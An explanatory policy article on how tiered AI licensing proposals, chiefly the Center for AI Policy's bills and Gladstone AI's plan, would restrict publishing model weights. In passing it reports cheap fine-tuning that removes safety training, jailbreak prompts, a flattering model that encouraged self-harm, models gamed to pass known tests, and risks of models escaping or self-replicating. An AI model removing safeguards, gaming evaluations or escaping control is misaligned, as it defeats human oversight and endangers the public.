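# Restrictions on Publishing Model Weights in Proposed Tiered AI Licensing Regimes

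## What does publishing a model's weights mean, and what is a tiered licence?

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish them, so that anyone can download the model and run it. Some AI safety advocates have drafted laws that would sort AI systems into tiers of concern and require a government licence for the higher tiers. A system's tier would also determine whether its developer may publish the weights freely, only with a permit, or not at all.

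### Weights and fine-tuning

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) prints the first ten weights of Meta's Llama 3 70B to show how little a reader can learn by looking at them. They begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The "70B" stands for 70 billion such numbers. The program that runs the model has fewer than 300 lines and mostly multiplies lists of numbers and adds up the results.

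Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better, and repeats. This repetition is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and a person who downloads the finished weights gets the trained model without paying to develop it.

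Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as the original training, but it starts from existing weights instead of random ones and needs far less computation. Howard gives the example of a version of Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the government's line. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03% of the original training time, and the new version called Taiwan a sovereign state with a disputed status and described mass detention of Uyghurs. Western readers will probably consider that an improvement, but fine-tuning works equally well for changes they would not welcome.

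One of those directions is the removal of safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon, and further training can undo the refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reports that one group stripped the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and that another did something similar to open models with roughly one hundred examples. Those models are now old, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work laborious. Filters that sit outside the model and screen its inputs and outputs are even easier to remove, because someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out.

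Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which this happened while users were adapting a model for something harmless, and standard evaluations often failed to flag the change.

Users also get around the protections on closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed protections through the fine-tuning services that some providers sell. But the provider can notice such an attack and cut off the customer's access.

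Most people who download weights want to run, modify or study the model. Running it on their own computers lets them keep their data private, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to a technology company. They can also adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected, compress it to fit cheaper hardware, or merge it with another model. Researchers can examine its internals, which they can't do through a chat window. These benefits are why few people propose closing every model, and why the drafts use tiers.

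### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model can watch for misuse, slow down or block an account, repair a fault, and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things to the copies that other people hold. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it.

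Copies of published weights already in circulation cannot be recalled, but the number of people who can find and run one can still be reduced. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does not stop determined ones. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 report on open weights that the French company Mistral AI had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which to delete anything. NTIA also noted that very large models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown order has more effect than on a laptop.

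Publishing a model's weights also makes safety testing less informative, because an evaluation examines only one particular set of weights. Toh and Jain call the released model A and its descendants A₁ to Aₙ, the versions that others fine-tune, compress, merge or connect to software tools. A may pass every test that some of its descendants would fail, yet nobody has to test the descendants before use. A serious evaluation of an open-weight model therefore has to include versions that the testers have deliberately tried to corrupt.

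### Open weights, open source and deployment

Most downloadable AI models are less open than the term "open source" implies, though journalists and companies often apply it to all of them. In software, open source means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the code under permissive terms. An AI model has more parts: the weights, the code that runs them, the code that trained them, and the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* arranges the possibilities on a scale. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next steps are access through an app, access through a programming interface (API), fine-tuning through that interface, downloadable weights, and finally a fully open release, which adds data and code without restrictions on use. Meta's Llama models are in the middle because their weights are public, but their training data and training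 code are not, and their terms of use are restrictive. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in *Unbundling AI Openness*, therefore treat open weights under permissive terms as necessary but not sufficient for real openness.

The weights matter most for a law about dangerous capabilities, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model without the training data. "Open-weight" is therefore a more precise term than "open-source".

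In the regulatory sense, a licence is something the state grants to a developer, but developers also use the word for the terms they set for their users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports customised licences with rules on acceptable use for 17.8% of the models it covers. These private terms are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although Meta's terms forbade it.

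Howard also distinguishes release from deployment. Release means making the weights and code available to someone else. Deployment means building and running a system, such as ChatGPT, that uses them. Either can happen without the other; for example, a company can deploy a model for years without releasing it.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, shows the problem with a law that doesn't distinguish between the two. By Howard's account, it used both words repeatedly and defined neither. It would have required developers of the largest models to test for extremely hazardous capabilities and, if they found any, to install reasonable safeguards. The operator of a deployed system can do this with filters, monitoring and human reviewers. The publisher of a model's weights has no equivalent, because the next user can retrain the model. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's main backer, said open-source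 developers could meet this duty, but if it applied to released models, it would have stopped them from publishing any model above the bill's compute threshold. Howard later added that staff in Sacramento had traced the problem to an error in a definition, which the drafters had meant for systems. Newer proposals raise the same question. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would require developers of advanced systems to keep a means of shutting them down. A company that hosts its model can comply, but one that has published the weights cannot shut down other people's copies.

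The main reason to regulate publication is that it is the last moment at which a single, identifiable party controls the model. Howard proposes regulating deployment instead of release, because a model's weights harm nobody until someone runs them. That is true, but some people who run a released model will disregard the law on deployment, and the developer can no longer stop them.

### What a licence does

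Under a licensing regime, an act is forbidden until an authority permits it. A drug company, for example, must submit trial results and get approval before it sells a new medicine. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal to license the most capable models, describes licensing in high-risk industries as usually combining prior permission with safety rules and regular reports to the government.

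Other kinds of regulation leave publishing weights lawful. A disclosure law requires developers to publish or report certain facts. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, is mostly a disclosure law. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), companies would publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Liability law applies later, when a victim sues. A fourth arrangement appears in a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of catastrophe, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government would therefore have to act to stop a release. A licensing regime instead requires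 the developer to get permission first, so an authority that is slow or undecided in effect blocks the release.

A licence also has to cover a particular act. *Frontier AI Regulation* considers two, developing a model and deploying it, and argues that a deployment licence alone may be inadequate because thieves can steal a model, or insiders leak it, before deployment. Publishing the weights is a third act a licence could cover. A regulator can normally withdraw a licence, and the holder must then stop. Withdrawing a licence to publish weights would prevent further releases but would not recall weights already published, so the regulator has to make the right decision before it allows a release.

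*Certified Safe* (2024) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND as prominent supporters of licensing, and both spoke for it before the US Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a framework, not yet a bill, under which AI companies would need a public charter and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The current US administration's executive order of June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary arrangement for the government to get early access to certain models. As Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026) notes, the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's steps, taken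 together, still amount to licensing in practice.

### Tiers and triggers

Tiered licensing proposals would require licences for only some models. The law would assign each system to a class, called a concern tier, that determines which duties apply. Under the Center for AI Policy's draft, permits are required from the third tier up. The Center is a US advocacy group. Such rules have mostly relied on two triggers to sort systems into tiers.

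The older measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments thus takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports at 10²⁶. Compute is a useful measure largely because a developer knows the figure before training starts. But training methods improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. In its recommendations, NTIA accepted such thresholds only as a first step in identifying models that deserve scrutiny.

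The other trigger is the capability a model shows in tests, such as whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. The June 2026 order uses this trigger. K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities that will be used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but a regulator can measure it only once a model exists, and a poor test will miss some capabilities. Toh and Jain would use both triggers, with compute as a floor and the higher result setting the tier.

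### Four rules for release

Once a system has a tier, the law can treat publication of its weights in four ways.

| Rule for the tier | What the developer must do before publishing | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | The developer may publish |
| Test | Evaluate the model and record or report the results | The developer may publish after the test |
| Permit | Apply, and show that the model meets the conditions | The developer may not publish |
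| Ban | No step is enough | The developer may not publish |

NTIA's 2024 report considered most of this range. It recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become widely available, and it listed licensing before release among the stronger measures that the government might one day need. It also distinguished a ban on publishing the weights, which still lets the public use the model through a hosted service, from a stricter ban that forbids hosted public access as well. The agency recommended neither ban at the time because it found too little evidence about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it.

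The table's rows are less distinct in practice. A test becomes a permit if the law sets a pass mark and an official has to confirm the result. A permit becomes a ban if complying with its conditions would require the publisher to do things it can no longer do once the weights are public, such as monitor users or shut the system down.

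## What does the Center for AI Policy's draft require before high-concern weights are published?

The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would bar developers from publishing the weights of a high-concern system without government permission, but it has no permit specifically for publication. A developer that wanted to publish would have to satisfy rules written mainly for companies that keep their weights private. The provision most helpful to that developer would be section 8(k), which requires the regulator to give open-source systems fair consideration.

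The Act is a model bill, written for members of Congress to adopt in whole or in part. The Center posted it in March 2024 and launched it publicly in April. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) describes it as matching one part of a longer plan by the company Gladstone AI. In the Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024), its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the incentives to deal fully with the risks of advanced AI. The clause descriptions below rely on *RTFB* (2024), a section-by-section review of the bill by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. He quotes some clauses and paraphrases others, so details of wording may differ from the bill's.

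### The four tiers

The bill would create the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The President would appoint its head, subject to Senate confirmation. Its senior staff could not own AI stocks or have worked at a leading AI company in the previous three years. The agency would apply four tiers.

| Tier | Which systems belong to it | What the developer must do | Publishing the weights |
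|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | No capability likely to pose a major security risk; at first, any system with a final training run below 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing | No permit needed |
| Medium concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, any system at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that is not in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month | No permit needed |
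| High concern (Tier 3) | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment | Permits needed |
| Extremely high concern | The agency would write the definition within 12 months of passage | Meet requirements that the agency would write within 30 months | In practice, a ban for now |

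The compute threshold is low. The earlier worked example uses about six times as much compute, and the EU's threshold is ten times as high. Mowshowitz thinks the figure should have been higher, but crossing it would require little of a publisher. Under section 7, the developer registers who is training the system, where and why, and the maximum compute to be used. It then tests the system on benchmarks each month. If the system scores 80% on any benchmark the bill designates, the developer must report the result and stop training, because the system is now high-concern and needs a permit.

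The draft's definition of Tier 1 refers to the compute used in a system's "final training run". If a short fine-tuning run counted as the final one, a modified copy of a much larger model would qualify as low-concern on compute alone. This is almost certainly unintended, and a better definition would count all the compute used to produce the weights.

A system can fall into Tier 3, the high-concern tier, because it has a dangerous capability, such as substantially speeding up work on a biological weapon. It can also be included merely because it is near the frontier, where, in the bill's words, the threats "are not yet fully understood". A model that is in the tier only because it was near the frontier should in principle drop out as better models appear, and its developer could then publish its weights without a permit.

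Under the draft, the agency would review its thresholds for high concern every September and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz points out that it would have no matching duty to relax a threshold that had become unnecessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post, *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, describes the rulemaking powers in section 6 as a one-way ratchet, since the agency could make permits harder to get almost at will but would have to make findings before making them easier to get. The text that Mowshowitz quotes on court review supports at least part of this. A court could not weaken or set aside a stricter definition or scoring rule without clear and convincing evidence either that doing so would pose no major security risk or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

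### Four permits, none of them for publication

A developer of a high-concern system would need four permits. The hardware permit covers one collection of machines, so a company must reapply if it substantially enlarges its data centre. The training permit covers one system with the features the developer declared in advance. The weights permit covers possession of a single set of weights. The deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, and the developer must reapply if it substantially changes either.

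Publishing weights would involve two of these permits. The weights permit regulates possession of high-concern weights, and everyone who downloads the file would possess them. Publication also changes the user base from a list of customers to anyone with an internet connection, so an existing deployment permit would not cover it.

Read literally, the draft would require permits for the developer, each person who downloaded the weights, and any hosting site, such as Hugging Face. The agency might decide that a permit to publish also covers the recipients. However, it would have to score applicants on how well they keep the weights from people without the proper permits, which suggests that recipients would need their own.

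Separate permits are useful because a company may be fit to train a system but not to store it securely, and a system that is safe to keep on a guarded server may be unsafe to offer to the public. Mowshowitz accepts this reasoning but worries about the paperwork, since a company would file many applications in the ordinary course of business. He asks whether officials would approve trivial changes quickly while still closely examining those that add real risk.

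### What the agency would score

Section 8(e) of the bill directs the agency to write rules for scoring each permit application and deciding what it takes to pass. The bill itself sets no fixed conditions that guarantee a permit. It lists precautions the rules could require, such as outside audits, attempts by hired experts to break in, limits on computing use, watermarks on outputs, and liability insurance. The agency would have to explain why it left out any listed precaution.

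Some scoring factors apply to every permit. The agency would consider the applicant's plans for insuring against or otherwise reducing risk, its plan for detecting and reporting incidents, and its record of forecasting its systems' capabilities. It would also consider the applicant's resources, abilities, reputation and willingness to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz dislikes this last group of factors because an applicant who follows every rule can still be refused, and officials could use them to favour established companies or punish a company that had annoyed the government. He also recognises that if the agency couldn't consider whether a company is trustworthy, it would have to write rules strict enough for untrustworthy ones.

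For weights, section 8(h) adds four factors:

- how well the applicant knows the real identities of its customers;
- how well it prevents theft of the weights;
- how well it limits access to those with the proper permits;
- how dangerous the weights are.

Mowshowitz finds the factors on theft and on access sensible. He is less sure about the factor on customers' identities, which seems to him a matter for the deployment permit unless "customer" means a business that will itself deploy the model. The factor on danger implies that some high-concern weights are more dangerous than others, and he would rather the bill spelled out these differences. This factor matters most to a would-be publisher because it concerns the model itself, while the other three concern how closely the applicant controls the file.

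Section 8(j) covers deployment. The agency would score:

- evidence that the system is "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably behaves as intended, under plausible conditions;
- a plan for traceability;
- a plan to prevent use, access and reverse engineering in places without adequate AI safety laws;
- a plan to keep later changes, such as fine-tuning and plug-ins, from making the system riskier;
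- a plan to monitor the system and shut it down if necessary;
- the danger that the system could advance AI capabilities itself, or survive, copy itself and spread without human help;
- the danger of direct catastrophe, for example through biological weapons or hacking.

Nearly all the plans on this list depend on the developer controlling the model after release, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights. Mowshowitz finds the fourth item puzzling even for closed models, because he assumes that fine-tuning a high-concern system would need its own permit anyway.

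The list has caused a public dispute about open source. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill at the Abundance Institute, wrote in *Reason* magazine that it would make all open-source AI projects track their users. In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe called this false and replied that open-source projects would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly, so as not to disadvantage open approaches. Green-Lowe is right that the bill would not affect all projects this way, because Tier 1 and Tier 2 projects would need no permit and so would not be scored on these factors. But a Tier 3 project's score would still depend partly on whether it knows its customers' identities and has a plan for traceability, and neither the fee exemption nor the duty of fairness would change that.

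### Section 8(k) on open source

Section 8(k) requires the agency to weigh the risks and benefits of "open source frontier AI systems" fairly and forbids automatic determinations about them. It also addresses systems that are only partly open.

The clause mentions the risk that such a system might be "difficult or impossible to remove from the market" if someone later finds it dangerous, and the benefits that "voluntary, collaborative, and transparent development of AI" brings to society. Every factor for weights and deployment that Mowshowitz lists measures a danger or a precaution against one, so an agency that only added up those scores would never have to consider a release's benefits. Under section 8(k), an open-source applicant could insist that the agency consider them. The clause doesn't specify how much the benefits should count, and the risk it mentions is present in every release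 of weights.

The procedural rule in 8(k)(3) would bar the agency from adopting a policy of granting or refusing every application to publish high-concern weights. The agency would have to score each system on all the factors. An applicant would therefore get a hearing and, presumably, reasons, but the agency would use the same scoring factors as for anyone else.

Mowshowitz criticizes the clause. He thinks an open-weight system would score nothing on five of the eight deployment factors he counts in the bill's original text, and that taking those factors seriously would require making open high-concern weights illegal. In his view, any sensible precautions would raise the same problem. Placing a system in Tier 3 means judging that it could do great harm, and precautions against that harm depend on somebody keeping control of the system, while open weights are meant to let people do what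 they like with it. He adds that anyone who doubts the harm is serious should oppose the whole bill.

This argument is strong for a system with a known dangerous capability. It is weaker for one that is in Tier 3 only because it is near the frontier, since nobody has yet judged that system dangerous. After testing, a panel might give it a good score for the danger of its weights and have real benefits to weigh against a small risk. Section 8(k) makes some sense for such cases. Arguably, though, a system that proves harmless was in the wrong tier and should be reclassified rather than granted a permit under rules it mostly fails.

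Mowshowitz summarises the rest of the section as asking, in effect, whether a so-called open-source system would be acceptable if it were not really open source, and he answers "maybe". Depending on the details, a developer might be allowed to share a high-concern system's source code, training data or both, but not its weights. Companies such as Meta currently do the reverse, publishing weights and withholding data and code. Researchers could learn a good deal from the code and data, but to run the model they would have to pay to train it again, which would require a training permit under the bill.

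One commenter on LessWrong asked for "a strong stand against dangerous open-weight models", and section 8(k) falls short of that.

### Existing systems, fees and narrow tools

The bill exempts existing systems from the permit requirements in section 8(c)(1). The exemption is almost necessary for weights that are already public, because without it many people would need permits for files they had downloaded lawfully.

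It is unclear whether the exemption covers modified versions of an exempt model. Permits otherwise apply to a particular set of weights, and a substantial change requires a new application. If the exemption works the same way, it covers only the original weights, and a person who fine-tunes them into something substantially different may need permits for the new system. If it extends to later versions, developers could keep improving the last generation of unregulated models, and publishing the results, for as long as those models were worth improving. The narrower reading fits the rest of the bill better, but it would also subject many small developers to the law if the models they started from were high-concern.

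Under Section 8(d), open-source applicants, researchers and users of the fast track would pay no application fee, and small businesses would get support. The bill gives no amounts. Mowshowitz remarks that any fee large enough to matter would be outrageous. If so, an exemption from a reasonable fee is worth little. Open-source developers would get no discount on the expensive parts of an application, which would be the security, the audits and perhaps the insurance. Section 14 also makes developers strictly liable for harm, with limited exceptions, and states that open source is not a defence.

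It is also unclear who would qualify. If "open source" were read strictly, a developer that published weights under restrictive terms and withheld its training data would have to pay.

The fast track is a form of less than two pages for tools with a narrow purpose. The bill's examples include self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Green-Lowe cites weather models as proof that the bill leaves harmless systems alone. Mowshowitz objects to image generators in particular, and says the decision should depend mostly on a system's capabilities and much less on its developer's intended use. His objection is stronger for published weights, because people who download a model are not bound by the purpose written on the form.

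### Extremely high-concern systems

The bill does not define the highest tier. Under section 9, the agency would have 12 months from passage to say which systems are extremely high-concern and 30 months to set the requirements for deploying them. It would have to consider whether:

- the system's architecture is fundamentally safe;
- mathematical proofs show that it is robustly aligned;
- it is "inherently unable" to help with weapons of mass destruction;
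- it is inherently unable to replicate on its own;
- it is inherently unable to speed up science or engineering enough to threaten national security.

Mowshowitz answers no to all five for any system powerful enough to belong in this tier. He allows that research on provably safe systems, or a new architecture, might one day change the first two answers. If a system met the last three conditions, he suspects that the agency had put it in the wrong tier. He therefore reads the section as a ban on building or deploying such systems until somebody learns how to make them safe, with the ban's starting point left blank.

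The section has no separate rule for weights and hardly needs one, because a developer that may not deploy a system may not publish its weights either. In principle, the section's conditions are more favorable to open release than those for Tier 3, because they describe properties of the system, whereas most of the Tier 3 factors describe the conduct of the system's owner. A model that could not help with a weapon, no matter how anyone modified it, would be as safe on a stranger's computer as on its developer's. For now, developers cannot build a powerful model of that kind, because others could fine-tune it to help.

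Until the agency wrote its definition, even the most capable system would presumably be treated as Tier 3, and its developer could apply under section 8(k) to publish its weights.

### One developer's path from training to publication

Suppose a company called Larkfield starts training a language model with a budget of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It expects the model to fall well short of the frontier, so it registers the run as medium-concern and tests the model every month. In the fifth month the model scores 83% on one of the designated benchmarks, which makes it a high-concern system. Larkfield reports the score and stops training, but it has no permits for the system it has already built.

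Larkfield first applies for the hardware and training permits. For the hardware permit, the agency scores Larkfield's checks on customers, cybersecurity and protection against physical theft. For the training permit, Larkfield must state the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why they are safe, and offer a theory that predicts how capabilities will develop. It must also submit a fixed compute budget and schedule, a plan to halt training if the predictions fail, and protections against the model escaping during training.

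Three people called "AI Judges", chosen at random, decide each application with help from private technical evaluators. They have 60 days, although the bill allows for the possibility that the agency may lack the capacity to meet this deadline. They can approve the application, reject it, ask for revisions or attach conditions. Larkfield gets both permits and finishes the training.

Larkfield needs a weights permit to keep the finished weights. It is well placed to get one because it stores the file on a guarded server and gives access to a few dozen named employees. It then gets a deployment permit for a hosted service with business customers in the United States. At this point Larkfield is a closed developer that has met the law's conditions.

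Larkfield now decides to publish its weights. It needs a new deployment permit because its user base will change completely, and its weights permit depends on security measures that publication would end. Larkfield pays no fee if it counts as open source. The panel can't refuse it merely for wanting to publish, and must hear its case that hospitals and universities would benefit. But most of the evidence that earned Larkfield its earlier permits no longer helps it on the scoring factors, because a guarded server can't protect a public file, and Larkfield can't identify future users or shut down their copies. It can rely only on its safety test results and an argument that these particular weights are not very dangerous.

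The panel might refuse, or it might approve on the condition that Larkfield gives the weights only to organisations that hold permits themselves. That condition would satisfy the access factor in section 8(h), and universities with permits could then study the model's internals. This would be a form of structured access instead of an open-weight release, and Larkfield would commit a felony if it knowingly broke the condition by posting the weights publicly.

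If the panel refuses, Larkfield can go to an appeal board, which may consider the whole case again, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal law gives defendants several chances because its worst error is to punish an innocent person, but the worst error here is to approve a dangerous system, and repeated appeals make that more likely. His point is stronger when the approval is for publication, because a developer who is wrongly refused can apply again, but nobody can undo a wrongful approval. Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Mowshowitz prints, notes with approval that the bill also guards against lax decisions by giving a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge a head who is not cautious enough.

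If each application took the full 60 days allowed, Larkfield's five would take 300 days when filed one after another. Larkfield could shorten this by filing some together. A developer that kept its weights closed would face most of the same delay, because only the last 60 days would come from applying to publish.

### The 2025 draft

A year later the Center replaced the bill with a narrower one, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center still described the new text as "relatively ambitious" compared with what Congress was discussing, and close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. In a later appeal for donations, Green-Lowe wrote that the Center would have to shut down unless it found more funding within 30 days.

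Under the new draft, a developer would need independent private auditors to certify that its safeguards were sufficient to prevent catastrophe before it could get a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025, *Center for AI Policy Unveils Model Legislation to Regulate Frontier AI Systems*). A federal office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audits and could demand further safeguards. The Act would not apply to narrow AI or to developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

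Neither the announcement nor the Center's page about the bill contains a rule on open weights, so it is unclear whether the 2025 text kept anything like section 8(k) or a separate permit for possessing weights. The announcement mentions only deployment permits. If publishing weights did not count as deployment, a developer could avoid the audit by releasing a model without ever running it as a service.

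The spending threshold probably affects open weights more than the audits do. If it applies to each model, it would exempt many leading models, which cost less than the threshold to develop. If it applies to a developer's total training spending, it would cover the largest companies but exempt smaller publishers of open weights. Either way, many developers that would have needed a permit under the 2024 draft could publish without one.

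Before certifying a model above the threshold for publication, an auditor would still have to decide how much credit to give to removable safeguards. The Center describes the law's purpose as keeping AI "under meaningful human control", which gives an auditor little reason to be generous.

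## How do other advocacy proposals tie open release to risk tier?

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would let the developer of a high-concern system apply for permission to publish its weights, though most applicants would probably fail. Some advocates would ban publication at that level. Others would keep most models open and control only who can download the riskiest ones. A proposal's strictness also depends on where its tiers begin, because a ban with a very high threshold may affect fewer models than a licence with a low one. Several proposals let a regulator set the thresholds.

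### Gladstone AI's action plan

Gladstone AI is a small US company that briefs government officials on AI. In 2022, the State Department commissioned an action plan from it under a $250,000 contract. The department received the plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in February 2024. The plan draws on conversations with more than 200 people, including officials, security experts and staff at the leading AI companies. According to a notice on its first page, the views are the authors' own and not the US government's.

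TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* describes a report recommending that the authorities "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison terms for violators. "Consider" leaves room for something milder, but Edouard Harris, a co-author, told TIME that the team had spent a lot of time looking for ways to avoid suggesting measures like this, so they evidently took a ban seriously.

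The authors were swayed by how cheaply someone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. In VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*, Harris accepted that open models help safety and security research, but he argued that the risks come to outweigh the rewards as models become more powerful. A model may look safe at release, but someone else may then fine-tune it into a weapon, and at that point, he said, "you just take the damage".

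### The breakout timeline

Harris and colleagues measure the effect of their rules with what they call an AI breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a system equal to the current state of the art from scratch. Nuclear policy uses a similar term, breakout time, for how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. In both cases, a longer time gives governments more warning.

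Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Matching GPT-4 in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, would require about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. By this simplified calculation, an actor would need 1,100 H100s to match GPT-4 in 18 months, or 2,200 to do it in nine. If researchers found a method that halved the computation, 550 chips would be enough for the 18-month schedule.

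Under the proposal by Harris and colleagues, government planners would first work out how much warning they need to prepare for an emergency. The regulator would then set computing limits that keep the breakout timeline at least that long, and would tighten them as training methods improved. The proposal's example target is 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions about the actor.

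Publishing the weights makes this calculation irrelevant, because an actor who can download a model doesn't have to train one. A government could restrict chips and license data centres for years, but a single release would remove the delay it had gained for models of that level. Stealing the weights would have much the same effect for the thief, which helps explain why the authors also worry about poor security at AI companies.

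The same reasoning exposes a weakness in the plan, because an actor who can't train a leading model can wait for someone in another country to publish a comparable one. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by an AI safety advocate, puts the best open-weight model about six months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, a US ban could not produce an 18-month delay unless foreign developers also stopped publishing. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, raised a similar objection when speaking to TIME in 2024, asking whether the open-source community would move to Europe. The GPT-4 example is now out of date, since people can download much better models.

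The authors also recognised that better algorithms might eventually make it impractical to control AI through computing power. They suggested that the regulator explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm the US industry and prove unworkable. Mowshowitz lists FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of a model's central calculations, among the published advances that worried them.

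### Gladstone's example tiers

Mowshowitz describes four tiers in the full plan. Tier 2 starts at 10²³ FLOP, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A system also enters Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only developers of Tier 2 systems would have to run the test. The plan treats Tier 4 systems as too dangerous to develop for now because humans might lose control of them.

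These are very low thresholds. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, would fall in Tier 3, and GPT-4 would fall in Tier 4 although it was already on sale. TIME's account differs slightly, placing the example ban on training just above the level of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

A commenter writing for the authors replied to Mowshowitz that all the numbers illustrated how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that none was a recommendation. The commenter explained that AI was changing too quickly for a concrete figure to stay valid for long. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the figures as a proposal anyway.

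The plan describes a leak of Tier 3 weights as "an irreversible event that could create significant national security risk". Mowshowitz infers from this and the security requirements that developers could publish weights in Tier 1 but not in Tier 3, and he is unsure about Tier 2. He doubts that publishing GPT-3.5 would have done much harm, even in 2024. He would start a duty to protect weights no lower than 10²⁵ FLOP, and more probably at 10²⁶.

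The liability rules would further discourage developers from publishing weights. Creators of AI systems would have a duty of care that includes safeguarding the weights of advanced models, and Mowshowitz reads this duty as itself a ban on open weights. A developer could also enter Tier 3 voluntarily in return for protection from strict liability (liability without proof of fault), but this option would not help an open-weight developer if Tier 3 requires keeping the weights secure.

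The restrictions were not meant to be permanent. Harris told VentureBeat that early controls and research into how dangerous someone can make an open model would allow open releases to "scale up" safely. He added that nobody yet knew how to measure that danger. The regulator could raise the compute threshold once enough evidence showed that leading systems were safe, and lower it if testers found dangerous capabilities in existing ones.

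But according to The Decoder's *Banning open source AI models*, the plan also warns against relying on the most obvious evidence, safety tests, because a developer that knows the questions can adjust its model superficially to pass. A publisher would then need other proof that its weights were safe, such as outside tests with unpublished questions. In a guide for Congress, Gladstone AI recommends open hearings on licensing and liability that address the limits of current evaluations.

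### How closely the Center for AI Policy followed the plan

Gladstone's plan has five "lines of effort", or groups of measures. Under the fourth, Congress would create a licensing agency, establish civil and criminal liability, and define emergency powers. The Center for AI Policy presented its bill as the counterpart to this fourth line of effort, and the bill contains all three elements. The agency has the same name in both, the Frontier AI Systems Administration. The Center said it was proud to work alongside Gladstone but did not necessarily agree with every suggestion in the plan.

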